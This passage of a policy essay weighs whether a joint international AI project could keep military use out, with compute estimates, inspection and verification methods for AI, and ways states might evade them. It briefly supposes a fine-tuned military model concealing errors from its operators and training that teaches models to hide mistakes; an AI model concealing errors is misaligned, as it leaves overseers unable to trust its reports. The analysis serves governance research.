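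Members that are not neutral may also object, because allies sometimes disagree about a war. A government that opposed a war would have helped to build the model its partner was using in it. If members had a vote on each military use, as Forethought's rule on deployment might imply, their partners' armed forces would have good reason to use a different model.

The project's researchers may not have joined to do military work either. Abecassis and colleagues note that 87 of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. They hope to attract these people with good pay, large computers and a responsible project "in the service of their homelands and of humanity". Some researchers will see no conflict between that mission and strengthening the members' armed forces, but those who left a big company because of its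 defence contracts probably will.

Google's experience suggests that staff objections matter, at least for a time. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract lapse. Eight years later it was among the companies that agreed to put their models on classified networks.

A project could keep its civilian staff away from military work by leaving all the adaptation to national teams. Secrecy would probably require this anyway. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026) expects the number of company staff in the United States who are cleared to see secret threat information to stay small and limited to American citizens. The civilian researchers would then never see a target list, but their improvements to the base model would all reach the people who did. Open-source programmers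 are already in a similar position.

### Training a second frontier model

Members could avoid these problems by keeping the shared model civilian and training separate frontier models for their armed forces. The race between states would then continue in the military programmes. It might become more dangerous, because these models would be secret and each government would have to guess how good the others' were.

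It would also use up computing power. Abecassis and colleagues give figures for October 2025, based on Epoch AI's list of known computing clusters: 1,079,000 H100 equivalents in the United States, 231,000 in China and 79,000 in the other G7 countries together. Suppose the last group wants to train a shared model with 10²⁷ FLOP, the size above which Forethought would require the project's approval. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, about 40% of an H100's usual peak, the time needed is

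days = 10²⁷ ÷ (chips × 4 × 10¹⁴ × 86,400)

| Chips used for the run | H100 equivalents | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Other G7 countries, all chips | 79,000 | 366 |
| Other G7 countries, with 30% reserved for defence | 55,300 | 523 |
| China, all chips | 231,000 | 125 |
| United States, all chips | 1,079,000 | 27 |

Reserving 30% of the chips for defence would delay the shared model by 157 days, and a model can fall behind in less time than that. The reserve would not give the military a frontier model either, because a second run of the same size would take more than three years on 23,700 chips.

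These figures are idealised, because the list of clusters is incomplete, no country would give all its chips to one training run, and the chips are spread over many sites. They are also more than a year old. Abecassis and colleagues expected five European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 specialised chips each by 2027, and in November 2026 Xinhua reported that the European Commission was planning seven. If five of them came into use and each chip was only as good as an H100, the shared run would take 58 days, or 83 with 30% reserved for defence. Reserving a share of the chips therefore adds much less time once the members have plenty, although the American total will have grown as well.

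Abecassis and colleagues also project what it will cost to stay at the frontier.

| Projected cost in billions of dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

The rows overlap because the cost of a run includes a share of the hardware. That cost excludes salaries, and a leading company may do several large runs a year. If three members each built a military cluster of this size in 2028 in addition to the shared one, the four clusters would cost about $82 billion, instead of $21 billion for the shared one alone.

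The projections assume that past growth continues, at 2.4-fold a year for training runs and 1.9-fold a year for clusters. They may be far too low. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected runs costing $5–10 billion by 2026. At 2.4-fold growth, the leading run would cost about $38 billion in 2030, whereas Forethought projects $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

Even on the lower figures, Abecassis and colleagues doubt that any single bridge power could maintain a frontier programme without something close to a war economy. Most members of a joint project therefore could not realistically choose a separate military model, but the United States could. If it led the project, the American military might have its own frontier model while its allies' forces had to adapt the shared one or do without.

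So far, even the American military has preferred to buy frontier models rather than build its own. When its dispute with Anthropic came to a head in February 2026, it had no other frontier model on its classified systems. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90% of the work had moved to other companies by September. Emil Michael, the Defense Department's research chief, said it had been a mistake to rely on one model, whoever made it. The department could switch because several American companies had a good alternative. A Canadian or Dutch ministry that fell out with the board of a joint project would have to find an alternative abroad.

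### What the shared project frees for military use

Even if the programmes were separate, the shared model could free national resources for military work. Critics of the US–India nuclear deal raised the same fungibility problem about uranium. Suppose a government's universities and civil service train their own models on 10,000 H100 equivalents. Once the shared model arrives, they no longer need to, and the government gives the chips to its defence ministry. At the rate assumed above, the ministry could complete a run of 10²⁵ FLOP about every 29 days. The government would have done this without taking chips from the joint project or breaking any promise about the shared model.

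Chips can also reach the military more directly. McFaul and Bresnick found hundreds of Chinese military requests for advanced American-designed AI hardware made between 2023 and 2026, including some for chips under export control. One unit wanted time on a supercomputer whose owner could provide Nvidia chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the Chinese military can't rely on American chips because of the security risk, and many of the requests require domestic technology. McFaul and Bresnick accept that they cannot tell from the requests how many American chips the military uses. They still favour export controls, partly because slowing China's civilian laboratories would also slow the military, which adopts their models.

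Researchers are scarcer than chips and harder to divide between military and civilian projects, because someone who has spent two years keeping a training run stable across 50,000 chips can take that experience to a weapons laboratory. But a national military programme may struggle to hire. Forethought thinks some of the best American researchers would be reluctant to work for a government project and that an international one could recruit them more easily. A joint project could therefore train people whom the military programmes could not have attracted at the start but might hire later.

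Training methods pass most easily from one programme to another. If the joint project finds a way to halve the computing needed for a given result, a member with 50,000 military chips can do what would otherwise take 100,000. The effect is greater than in the uranium case because a reactor can burn each tonne only once, while every member can use a better training method in both programmes at once. Members could keep such methods secret from outsiders, but they could hardly keep them from the national researchers who helped develop them.

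### The case for a national track

The best argument for letting members keep a military programme is that they would probably not join otherwise. France accepted Euratom only because the treaty left it free to build a bomb. The American order of June 2026, which cut off NATO along with everyone else, gave governments a recent reason to want their own systems. Most allies don't trust each other enough to let their defence depend on one shared set of servers.

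A national military programme would not necessarily require a second frontier model, because many military systems do narrow tasks. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines thousands of Chinese military requests from 2023 and 2024, many of them for tools that improve sensor data, combine information from several sources or help commanders decide. Software that picks out a ship in a radar image may have to run on a small chip inside a missile, with no connection to a data centre. A frontier model would be too large and too slow for this, and its broader abilities would not help. States could develop such systems at home without taking many resources from a joint project.

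A lot of military work is ordinary administration. A person familiar with the military's use of OpenAI's models told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the vast majority of this use is unclassified and consists largely of routine paperwork in personnel, logistics and contracting. An ordinary civilian model could do most of that work, if the shared project's members were willing to let armed forces use it for tasks such as payroll.

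That leaves intelligence analysis, cyber operations and planning, where general ability matters most. Fudan University researchers argue that this part of military AI is growing. American military AI used to consist of separate projects, such as image recognition or the control of unmanned vehicles. Now, in their view, the United States is connecting frontier models to operational data on classified networks, so that its forces can keep upgrading them. The Chinese requests have shifted the same way. Most of those Probasco and colleagues examined came before DeepSeek's models became widely known in early 2025, and newer ones are for language models to help run command systems.

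A military track limited to narrow systems and fine-tuning would still delay the shared model only modestly. If the G7 countries other than the United States had reserved 10% of their October 2025 chips for it, the shared training run would have taken 407 days instead of 366. But their armed forces would then have needed the shared model for intelligence, cyber operations and planning, the uses that governments least want to entrust to anyone else.

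## Could members check that nothing is diverted?

If members promise to keep a shared model out of intelligence and cyber operations, their partners will want to be able to detect *diversion*, the movement of models, computing or knowledge from permitted to forbidden use. Nuclear inspectors can do this fairly well for uranium and plutonium. Whether anyone could do it for AI depends largely on how easily outsiders can tell military uses from civilian ones, and on what else they would learn from an inspection.

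### The dead zone

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) starts from a trade-off. An arms control agreement has to give each state enough information to catch cheating, but inspections may also expose secrets unrelated to the agreement.

The parties need more monitoring when distinguishability is low, meaning that the military and civilian versions of a technology look alike, come from the same production process, operate in similar places and can quickly be converted from one to the other. That monitoring exposes more secret information when the technology is highly integrated, which happens when it is cheap and has many uses across the armed forces and the economy.

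Outsiders cannot tell whether an enrichment plant is making reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors have to go inside, but they learn little there about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but their concern was limited to the nuclear industry. Warships, by contrast, have many uses within a navy, but a battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, so the naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 did not need inspectors.

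| | Easy to distinguish | Hard to distinguish |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with various kinds of checks | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspection |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspection or none | Cyber weapons, and space technology since 1970: no agreement |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone", because states there need intrusive inspection but cannot afford to allow it.

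To test the theory, they listed 24 technologies that states have armed themselves with, from early firearms to cyber weapons. Because some technologies changed over time, this gave 29 episodes. They rated each episode on both properties and looked at which agreements states reached, which talks failed and what role inspection played. By their own ratings, 23 episodes strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately and five are neutral. Four of the five episodes in the dead zone produced no agreement. The fifth produced the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

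The talks on anti-satellite weapons, which failed three times between 1978 and 1989, show how this happens. By then, a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. Soviet negotiators wanted to ban the American Space Shuttle as a weapon, and the Americans struggled to prove that it was not one. Inspections might have helped, but in 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian space systems.

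The evidence on AI itself is indirect, because Vaynman and Volpe left out of their study technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as microprocessors and electricity, and AI is more like those than like a missile. They argue that AI belongs in the dead zone because military AI will probably look like civilian AI to anyone who cannot examine the inside of the system, and states will refuse to let foreigners do so when the same methods are used in so much else. The theory is also mainly about rivals. Partners in a joint project would have less to fear from each other's inspectors, as Euratom's members did, though intelligence agencies keep many secrets from allies too.

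Hickey, who wrote *The GPT Dilemma* while at OpenAI, rates distinguishability as very low for algorithms, low for data, low to medium for computing power, medium for software and high for military hardware. Fine-tuning data is more revealing than the general text used in the main training run. A collection of satellite pictures of missile launchers, for instance, would be hard to explain as civilian.

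Hardware is the easiest to judge because its design limits what it can do. The American Aegis system could intercept short- and medium-range missiles but would have been little use against Russia's long-range ones, so the United States could credibly say that it was deploying Aegis against Iran. A general-purpose model's design doesn't reveal its intended use in this way. Hickey also expected military systems to use older chips than civilian ones, which would have helped outsiders tell them apart, but the Chinese military's requests for H100s suggest that military systems don't always use older chips.

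### A copy leaves nothing missing

Suppose a shared model has a trillion parameters, each stored as one byte. The whole model is a file of one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A 10-gigabit connection carries 10 billion bits a second, so copying the file takes

8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. If a nuclear inspector applied the usual accounting to the server, it would have held one set of weights in the morning and one in the evening, with no recorded shipments. The amount unaccounted for would be zero, and it would still be zero after a hundred copies.

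A guarded data centre can at least slow a thief down by limiting outgoing traffic, since most users receive text, which takes up little bandwidth. At 10 megabits a second, the same copy would take more than nine days to send, which gives somebody time to notice. Limiting traffic doesn't help if a defence ministry already holds a copy.

### No weapons-grade model

Nuclear inspectors also have a scale for uranium, the enrichment level, but nobody has a comparable one for AI. Moonshot's models more than doubled their score on a test of writing exploits within about three months, but neither score marks the point at which a model becomes a weapon. The danger also depends on how quickly defenders repair their software, so a score that is safe one year might be dangerous the next.

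Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn make a similar point in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an article for AI Frontiers. They argue that even a crude atomic bomb transforms a country's position, so having one at all matters most, whereas the military value of AI rises gradually with performance. They add that AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, and that a few suppliers can withhold plutonium and enriched uranium but no essential input to AI.

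Advanced chips come closest to something inspectors could count, but smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of them to China, and Chinese companies may eventually make their own. If open models slightly behind the frontier are good enough for most military work, states will also need the best chips less. Horowitz and Kahn would rather build on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. NIPP, an American security think tank, likewise calls it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that inspectors can count and cap (2026).

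These arguments are strongest against trying to stop AI from spreading. Partners in a joint project, by contrast, would already have agreed to share a model and would want to know how each of them uses it. But they would still need a line between permitted and forbidden uses, and AI's gradual scale has no clear point at which to draw it.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. For example, it can show that a successful nuclear policy would fail for AI. Material accounting would fail if inspectors tried to apply it to model weights, although it works better for chips.

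### What inspectors could check

Inspectors could count a member's chips and compare the total with records of sales and imports. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, assumes that states would first gather their chips in monitored facilities. People on site, or devices on or near the chips, could then check what the chips were doing.

Inspectors could also audit a training run after the developer declares it. The developer would save copies of the weights at intervals, along with the data used in between. Inspectors would pick one of these intervals at random, rerun the training from the saved copy at its start, and check whether the result matched the next saved copy. A cryptographic proof could in principle show the same thing without revealing the data.

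Some processors have a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area that can sign a statement about the code it has run without revealing the code. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes the method as suitable for tasks on a single chip but not yet for frontier training, because current versions do not work across many chips.

Other researchers prefer to measure from outside the chip, so that inspectors don't have to trust it. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) checks declared work by measuring the electric current that chips draw. The accompanying recordings, from Nvidia H200 chips, include training hidden inside work declared as serving users. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record all data that enters or leaves a cluster. Inspectors could use the record to test whether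 a declaration was true, but not whether the declared work was allowed.

A member could also disguise forbidden work as permitted work, or do sensitive research on a secret cluster and use the monitored one only for large runs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) therefore suggests that inspectors also review the training data. This would come closest to revealing a model's purpose, since naval patrol reports, for example, are easy to tell apart from medical records. However, training data is also what a navy would be least willing to show. If members trusted none of these methods, they could switch chips off and let rival inspectors confirm it, as *The Closing Window* (2026) proposes as a last resort, but then nobody could use those chips for civilian work either.

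The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) is more optimistic than the dead-zone theory. It concludes that, even on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, states could verify rules on AI development and deployment in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. One of its schemes would require data centres to install special verification hardware, most of which does not exist yet. In 2026 the American think tank IFP was still recommending that government and industry set up test sites and build a fully verifiable data centre.

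### Better monitoring is also better spying

Even with better equipment, inspections would still risk exposing secrets. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, imagines an agreement between the United States and China to declare every training run above a certain size. The same cluster of chips might serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes. To check that a run stayed below the limit, an inspector might ask how many chips there were, how they were connected, how busy they were and what they were running. The answers would also show how fast the country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks were and which sites did secret work.

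Sending less data helps only partly. A series of summary reports could still reveal how often a laboratory ran experiments, and gaps in the series could reveal how reliable its chips were. A rival could combine the reports with satellite pictures, electricity use and job advertisements. It could also keep the reports and analyse them years later with better AI, so a government has to consider what they might reveal in future as well as now.

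Daley expects these problems to make each other worse. A government that fears spying provides less data, which leaves its partners less certain that it is complying. Domestic opponents of the agreement use this uncertainty to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying. A technically better monitor can therefore make agreement harder.

Something similar happened in the 1963 talks on a nuclear test ban. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, but neither number followed from the science. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests.

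Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring that shows whether a state is complying without revealing anything else, and that lets the inspected state check what the inspectors collected and kept. Daley admits that nobody has shown that this works against a hostile government. It might be easier among allies who already exchange some intelligence.

If inspectors discover a forbidden training run only after someone has copied the finished model, it is too late to prevent the breach. Daley therefore wants checks during training, with a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity.

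### Why size is easier to check than purpose

A large training run is hard to hide. Completing 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days would take about 320,000 H100s, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, so the chips alone would need about 225 megawatts, roughly the output of one of India's smaller power reactors. Inspectors could look for the building, the power supply and the chip purchases without knowing what the model was for.

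Members would have much less to look for when checking a rule about purpose. A hospital searching its own software for flaws and an intelligence agency searching an adversary's would run the same model on the same kind of chip for a similar length of time, and would draw similar power. To distinguish them, an inspector would have to read the requests and know whose software was being searched. The hospital might allow that, but the agency would not.

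Even a size limit would need regular revision. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, and some models improve when given more time for each answer, without a new training run. A member might also split a run between companies or countries. Hickey adds that limits on computing power are blunt, often restricting civilian and military work alike.

In a joint project, checking compliance with a limit on the size of training runs would mainly show whether a member was secretly training its own frontier model. It would not reveal whether a ministry was using the shared weights for military work, because neither fine-tuning nor ordinary use requires a large training run.

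### Marking military AI

Vaynman and Volpe returned to the problem in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). They propose making military systems that use AI easier to recognise, because they consider it hopeless to control AI itself. An "AI cartel" of leading states and companies would set common standards for these systems, which could include digital watermarks, special chips, development on isolated networks and decisions that a person can trace and audit. The cartel would supply its military AI only to those who comply, much as nuclear suppliers require inspections. Companies might join to keep government customers or to avoid losing markets. The American chemical industry accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because staying outside could have cost it $600 million a year.

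Long-range missiles are a precedent. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze, partly because the Soviet space programme used the same rockets and launch sites as the military. The Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s both countries were putting missiles in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still took off from well-known sites above ground. American intelligence could now tell the two apart, and the United States stopped demanding inspections.

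But each country built silos to protect its missiles from attack, not to help the other's inspectors. States have weaker reasons to mark military AI. Vaynman and Volpe argue that visible weapons deter enemies better, and that leading states would want to keep the option of limiting them later. But they accept that states will cheat if a secret advantage could be large or last long.

Checks could work for weapons. Members could agree that every AI-guided missile must contain a chip with a digital mark, and inspectors could open a sample of missiles to look for it. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, describe how inspectors once measured neutrons from warheads to distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They point out that AI offers no comparable physical measurement.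 A compulsory chip would give inspectors something physical to check in the missile.

The cartel could help states limit AI-guided missiles or drones, but it would not help members of a joint project find out whether a partner's intelligence agency was using the model's weights. A watermark can identify a military copy of a model, but an unmarked copy is not necessarily civilian, since a ministry that wanted to cheat could use one. Special chips would not help either, because the shared model has to run on ordinary chips to be useful to hospitals. An isolated network could make checking harder. Outsiders might recognise the site as military, but they would have more trouble learning which model was running there.

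Vaynman and Volpe (2023) suggest that states facing the dead zone might do better to regulate behaviour than capabilities. The American and Chinese presidents took a step in that direction in November 2026, when they agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI. But neither side has explained how this will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Other governments may see a missile strike, but they cannot easily tell whether a person or a model chose the target. Even when a violation is obvious, under a rule about behaviour they can respond only after the damage is done.

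## Can safety research be shared while development stays national?

Members would have much less to inspect if they shared only safety research, because there would be no shared model weights to divert. States already share some safety research on a small scale.

### Proposals for a joint laboratory

In 2023 Lewis Ho and colleagues described an "AI Safety Project" in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. Modelled on CERN and the ITER fusion experiment, it would give leading researchers large computers and engineering support, and get access to frontier models through agreements with the developers. Ho and colleagues warned that developers might not want to hand over their models, and that the project might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they could do the most good.

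CFG's proposed CERN for AI would be a joint development project with a strong focus on safety. Its first research area is how models work inside and how to make them reliable, but the others cover building cutting-edge systems, applications and hardware. CFG wants the institution to be able to advance the frontier one day, and estimates that it would cost €30–35 billion over the first three years.

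Governments have pooled far less than that. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) describes Britain's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI systems behave as intended, as the first pooled international fund of its kind. Canada signed a $1 million partnership with the British institute in July 2025 to fund such research, according to the Government of Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*. These grants require no exchange of secrets. They could matter most to countries that spend little on this research themselves, including most of the G7, according to the Paris Peace Forum.

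### What the institutes have done together

Governments began setting up AI safety institutes in late 2023, and an international network of these institutes started work in November 2024. It has members from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States, but not from China.

The American, British and Singaporean institutes ran a pilot test that month on Meta's Llama 3.1. Singapore, Japan and Britain led the next exercise, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists six other participants but not the United States. The testers put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages and found that the strength of the safeguards varied by language. A third exercise, in 2025,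 tested AI agents for fraud, hacking and leaks of sensitive information. It used tasks from public benchmarks and was mainly about how to run such tests.

In December 2025 the members renamed themselves the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* describes the change as a longer-term shift from a narrower focus on institutional safety frameworks to rigorous, comparable testing. Britain became the coordinator. The American member, CAISI, wrote in February 2026 that it would use the network's discussions to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

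The network completed its first joint guidance in July 2026. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance is for outside evaluators and covers choosing suitable tests, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at its best and keeping proper logs. The members plan to turn to AI agents next.

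This work is useful, but it falls far short of a joint laboratory. The closest cooperation has been between two members, the American and British institutes, which together tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024 and Kimi K3 in 2026. Even that depends on CAISI, the American institute. CAISI has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing reports, according to NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026).

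### What each kind of research gives away

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) examines four areas where states already cooperate or where prominent voices want them to. It considers how far work in each would expose rivals such as the United States and China to four risks: advancing dangerous capabilities for everyone, helping a rival catch up, revealing other national secrets, and giving a partner the chance to do harm.

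| Area | Advances the frontier | Helps a rival catch up | Reveals other secrets | Allows harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

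The ratings are reasoned judgements, not measurements, and they leave out the benefits of cooperating in each area. Bucknall and colleagues conclude that cooperation is harder in the areas in the lower two rows, but not that states should avoid it there.

Protocols are the safest to share because they mostly contain common knowledge. States might agree on what counts as an AI incident, or on what a company should do when a model crosses a danger threshold. They could also set common standards for protecting model weights without describing their own defences. The main danger is that governments and companies will use standards bodies to favour their own technology, as they have before.

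Verification research looks for ways to check claims about, for example, how much computing a training run used. It usually does nothing to improve the model, and the partners can decide in advance which facts a check will reveal. The Open Skies Treaty did this for surveillance flights by fixing the resolution of the sensors on board. Working jointly also helps, because each partner has more reason to trust a tool it helped build. A dishonest partner might hide a backdoor in the tool to fake compliance later. To make this harder, Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the code and paying people who find flaws in it.

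Infrastructure is riskier to share because it has many uses. A state could also use a shared computing cluster built for safety experiments to train a dangerous model, although the other users might notice. Testing software is safer to share. The network's members used Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot (unrelated to the Chinese company Moonshot AI) in their pilot.

How safely an evaluation can be shared depends largely on what it tests. A test for false or biased answers reveals little that is sensitive, but a test for biological weapons knowledge may contain some of that knowledge, and a developer who wants the capability can use the scores to measure progress towards it. Testers also look for ways to bring out a model's full ability, and these methods can themselves improve its performance. For instance, telling a model to "think step by step" raised its performance on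 many tasks, and developers later built the instruction into some of their products.

The network's guidance covers this kind of technique, so its members are already publishing advice on a subject that Bucknall and colleagues would treat carefully between rivals. The Canadian institute sets a different limit in *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published by Canada's industry department, ISED. The institute recommends that evaluators disclose their purpose, methods and uncertainty but withhold details that would enable misuse. According to UK AISI, such details include test data on weapons or hacking and what testers learn about getting past safeguards.

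RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) suggests that the United States might do better to avoid technical cooperation with China altogether and instead discuss risk management protocols and incident reporting. That would rule out joint work on verification, the technical area that Bucknall and colleagues consider safest.

Neither approach settles whether to share training methods that make a model behave as people want. These methods are central to safety research and probably have the most military value, but none of the four areas covers them.

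### Reliable models are useful to armies

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best-known example of a safety technique that also improves performance, and Bucknall and colleagues cite it as one. People compare a model's answers, and further training rewards the kind they prefer. Safety researchers helped to develop the method, which also turned erratic text generators into useful assistants.

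Shared safety research can also make military AI more useful. If a joint laboratory found a way to make models flag uncertain answers, the same method would stop a hospital's model from inventing drug doses and an army's model from inventing coordinates. One reason Anthropic gave for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons was that Claude was too unreliable, so a successful reliability project would weaken that objection.

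Research on obedience raises a similar problem, because a method that stops a model from ignoring its operator's instructions works for any operator, including one who wants to monitor political opponents. Researchers could also study how to make models refuse unlawful orders, but a defence ministry that asks for a model with few refusals is unlikely to adopt that work.

Members may not regard all this as a loss. A military model that mistakes an airliner for a bomber is dangerous to other countries too. A state will want its partner's military AI to be more reliable if it fears the partner's accidents more than its deliberate actions. Allies will usually worry more about accidents. For rivals the answer is less obvious, and it may depend on whether the system warns of attacks or chooses targets.

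### Studying the strongest models

Safety researchers also need access to models. For some tests they only have to send a model questions, but to find out how it reaches an answer they need to see its internal activity, and for other experiments they must retrain it. Deeper access makes their results more accurate, but it also makes the model easier to steal.

The Paris Peace Forum found that access to the most capable models has improved mainly for a small circle of national bodies and approved evaluators, while other researchers depend on terms that developers can withdraw. A model's measured hacking ability keeps rising as testers use more computing, so a poorer institute may underestimate what the model can do. Nationality can also restrict access. The American order of June 2026 covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, and would have denied the foreign staff of a joint laboratory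 access to Fable and Mythos.

A joint laboratory could avoid much of this by studying open-weight models, which are only some months behind the frontier. Those models would be enough for many questions about how models work, but not for questions such as how much AI is speeding up AI development, because the evidence for that is inside the leading companies.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises an investigation at Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined internal data and held about fifteen interviews. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025.

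Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company described the redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. Some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing confidential information.

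The same happened on a smaller scale in a companion piece, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR based this partly on a private version of the company's report.

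Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because evidence about how fast a laboratory is progressing can also show others how to go faster. This is a problem for a shared research body, since a government that hosted such a laboratory would probably guard the evidence from foreign partners at least as closely as Anthropic guarded it from competitors. A joint body could still send in a small trusted team, as happened with METR, and pass on only the team's conclusions, but members who doubted those conclusions would have little to check them against.

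Evaluators also have secrets, and *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current methods of outside testing protect those secrets particularly poorly. For example, an institute that used classified information to write test questions about weapons would not want a foreign developer to read them.

### Sharing locks with the Soviet Union

The usual precedent for helping a rival with safety is the *permissive action link*, a coded lock that keeps anyone without the code from detonating a nuclear weapon. The United States started fitting these locks to its weapons in Europe in the early 1960s. It shared the basic designs with the Soviet Union because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for Americans too. Bucknall and colleagues write that the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive facts about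 the weapons.

As the locks became more sophisticated and more closely tied to warhead design, they became harder to share. The United States declined to help China with them in the 1990s. After 2001 it helped Pakistan guard its arsenal but again withheld the locks, and Pakistani officials reportedly feared that an American device might contain a hidden kill switch. Fears of leaks and sabotage, two of the four risks that Bucknall and colleagues list for AI, had already hindered cooperation on nuclear safety.

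The locks also raised a mild version of the problem with reliable AI. They made it more acceptable to keep bombs at bases abroad, where a mutinous soldier or an ally might otherwise have used one, though they did not make the bombs more powerful.

The case for sharing AI safety methods is still strong where a method is easy to explain and does little for performance. Suppose researchers discover that a common training shortcut teaches models to hide their mistakes. They could warn every developer in a page of text, without revealing any weights. Keeping the warning secret would leave a rival with a more dangerous model, and the resulting accident might spread beyond the rival's borders. Formal cooperation would also add less to rivals' knowledge than it might seem, because their researchers already work together. China has been the largest source of foreign co-authors for American papers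 on AI safety since 2017, when it overtook Britain.

Verification also has a good precedent. In 1988, American and Soviet scientists each measured a nuclear test at the other country's site to compare methods. This work helped bring into force a stalled treaty limiting underground tests.

Official cooperation can still lapse when relations worsen. China and the United States opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016. NTI (2026), an American non-profit working on nuclear risks, reports that rivalry has since derailed official work on nuclear security, though experts from both countries still met at the centre in July 2026. RAND concludes from the example of the locks that contact between specialists can make cooperation possible later.

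### Would the findings reach military models?

Published findings would easily reach the armed forces. In several countries, safety research already has close institutional ties to intelligence agencies. Canada's signals intelligence agency helps fund publishable research on robust and safe AI, and Britain has paired its AI Security Institute with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA.

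National military programmes would share much less in return. According to the Paris Peace Forum, an American executive order of June 2026 added classified NSA tests of frontier models' hacking abilities, with findings to be shared only as appropriate. Suppose a navy fine-tunes a model on its patrol reports and discovers that the model has begun to conceal errors from its operators. Researchers at a joint laboratory would want to know, but a full account might reveal what the model was for and what the navy had been watching.

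Intelligence agencies have a partial answer in the "tear line", a less secret version of a report, written for wider circulation. Hersman recommends it for sharing information about AI threats with American companies, and a ministry could use it to describe a failure without revealing the mission. Hersman also warns that companies can face civil and criminal penalties for sharing findings covered by export controls, which makes it safer to stay silent. Hersman thinks a fully joint centre with allies would take too long to negotiate. It would be better, in Hersman's view, to build on existing links, such as the one between CAISI and the British institute, and perhaps add more partners later, including through the Five Eyes.

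Even a safety method that is shared with a ministry may not work there, because fine-tuning can undo safety training. A safeguard that worked in the civilian version of a model might fail after a year of training on classified reports, and the people who designed it would not be allowed to examine the retrained model.

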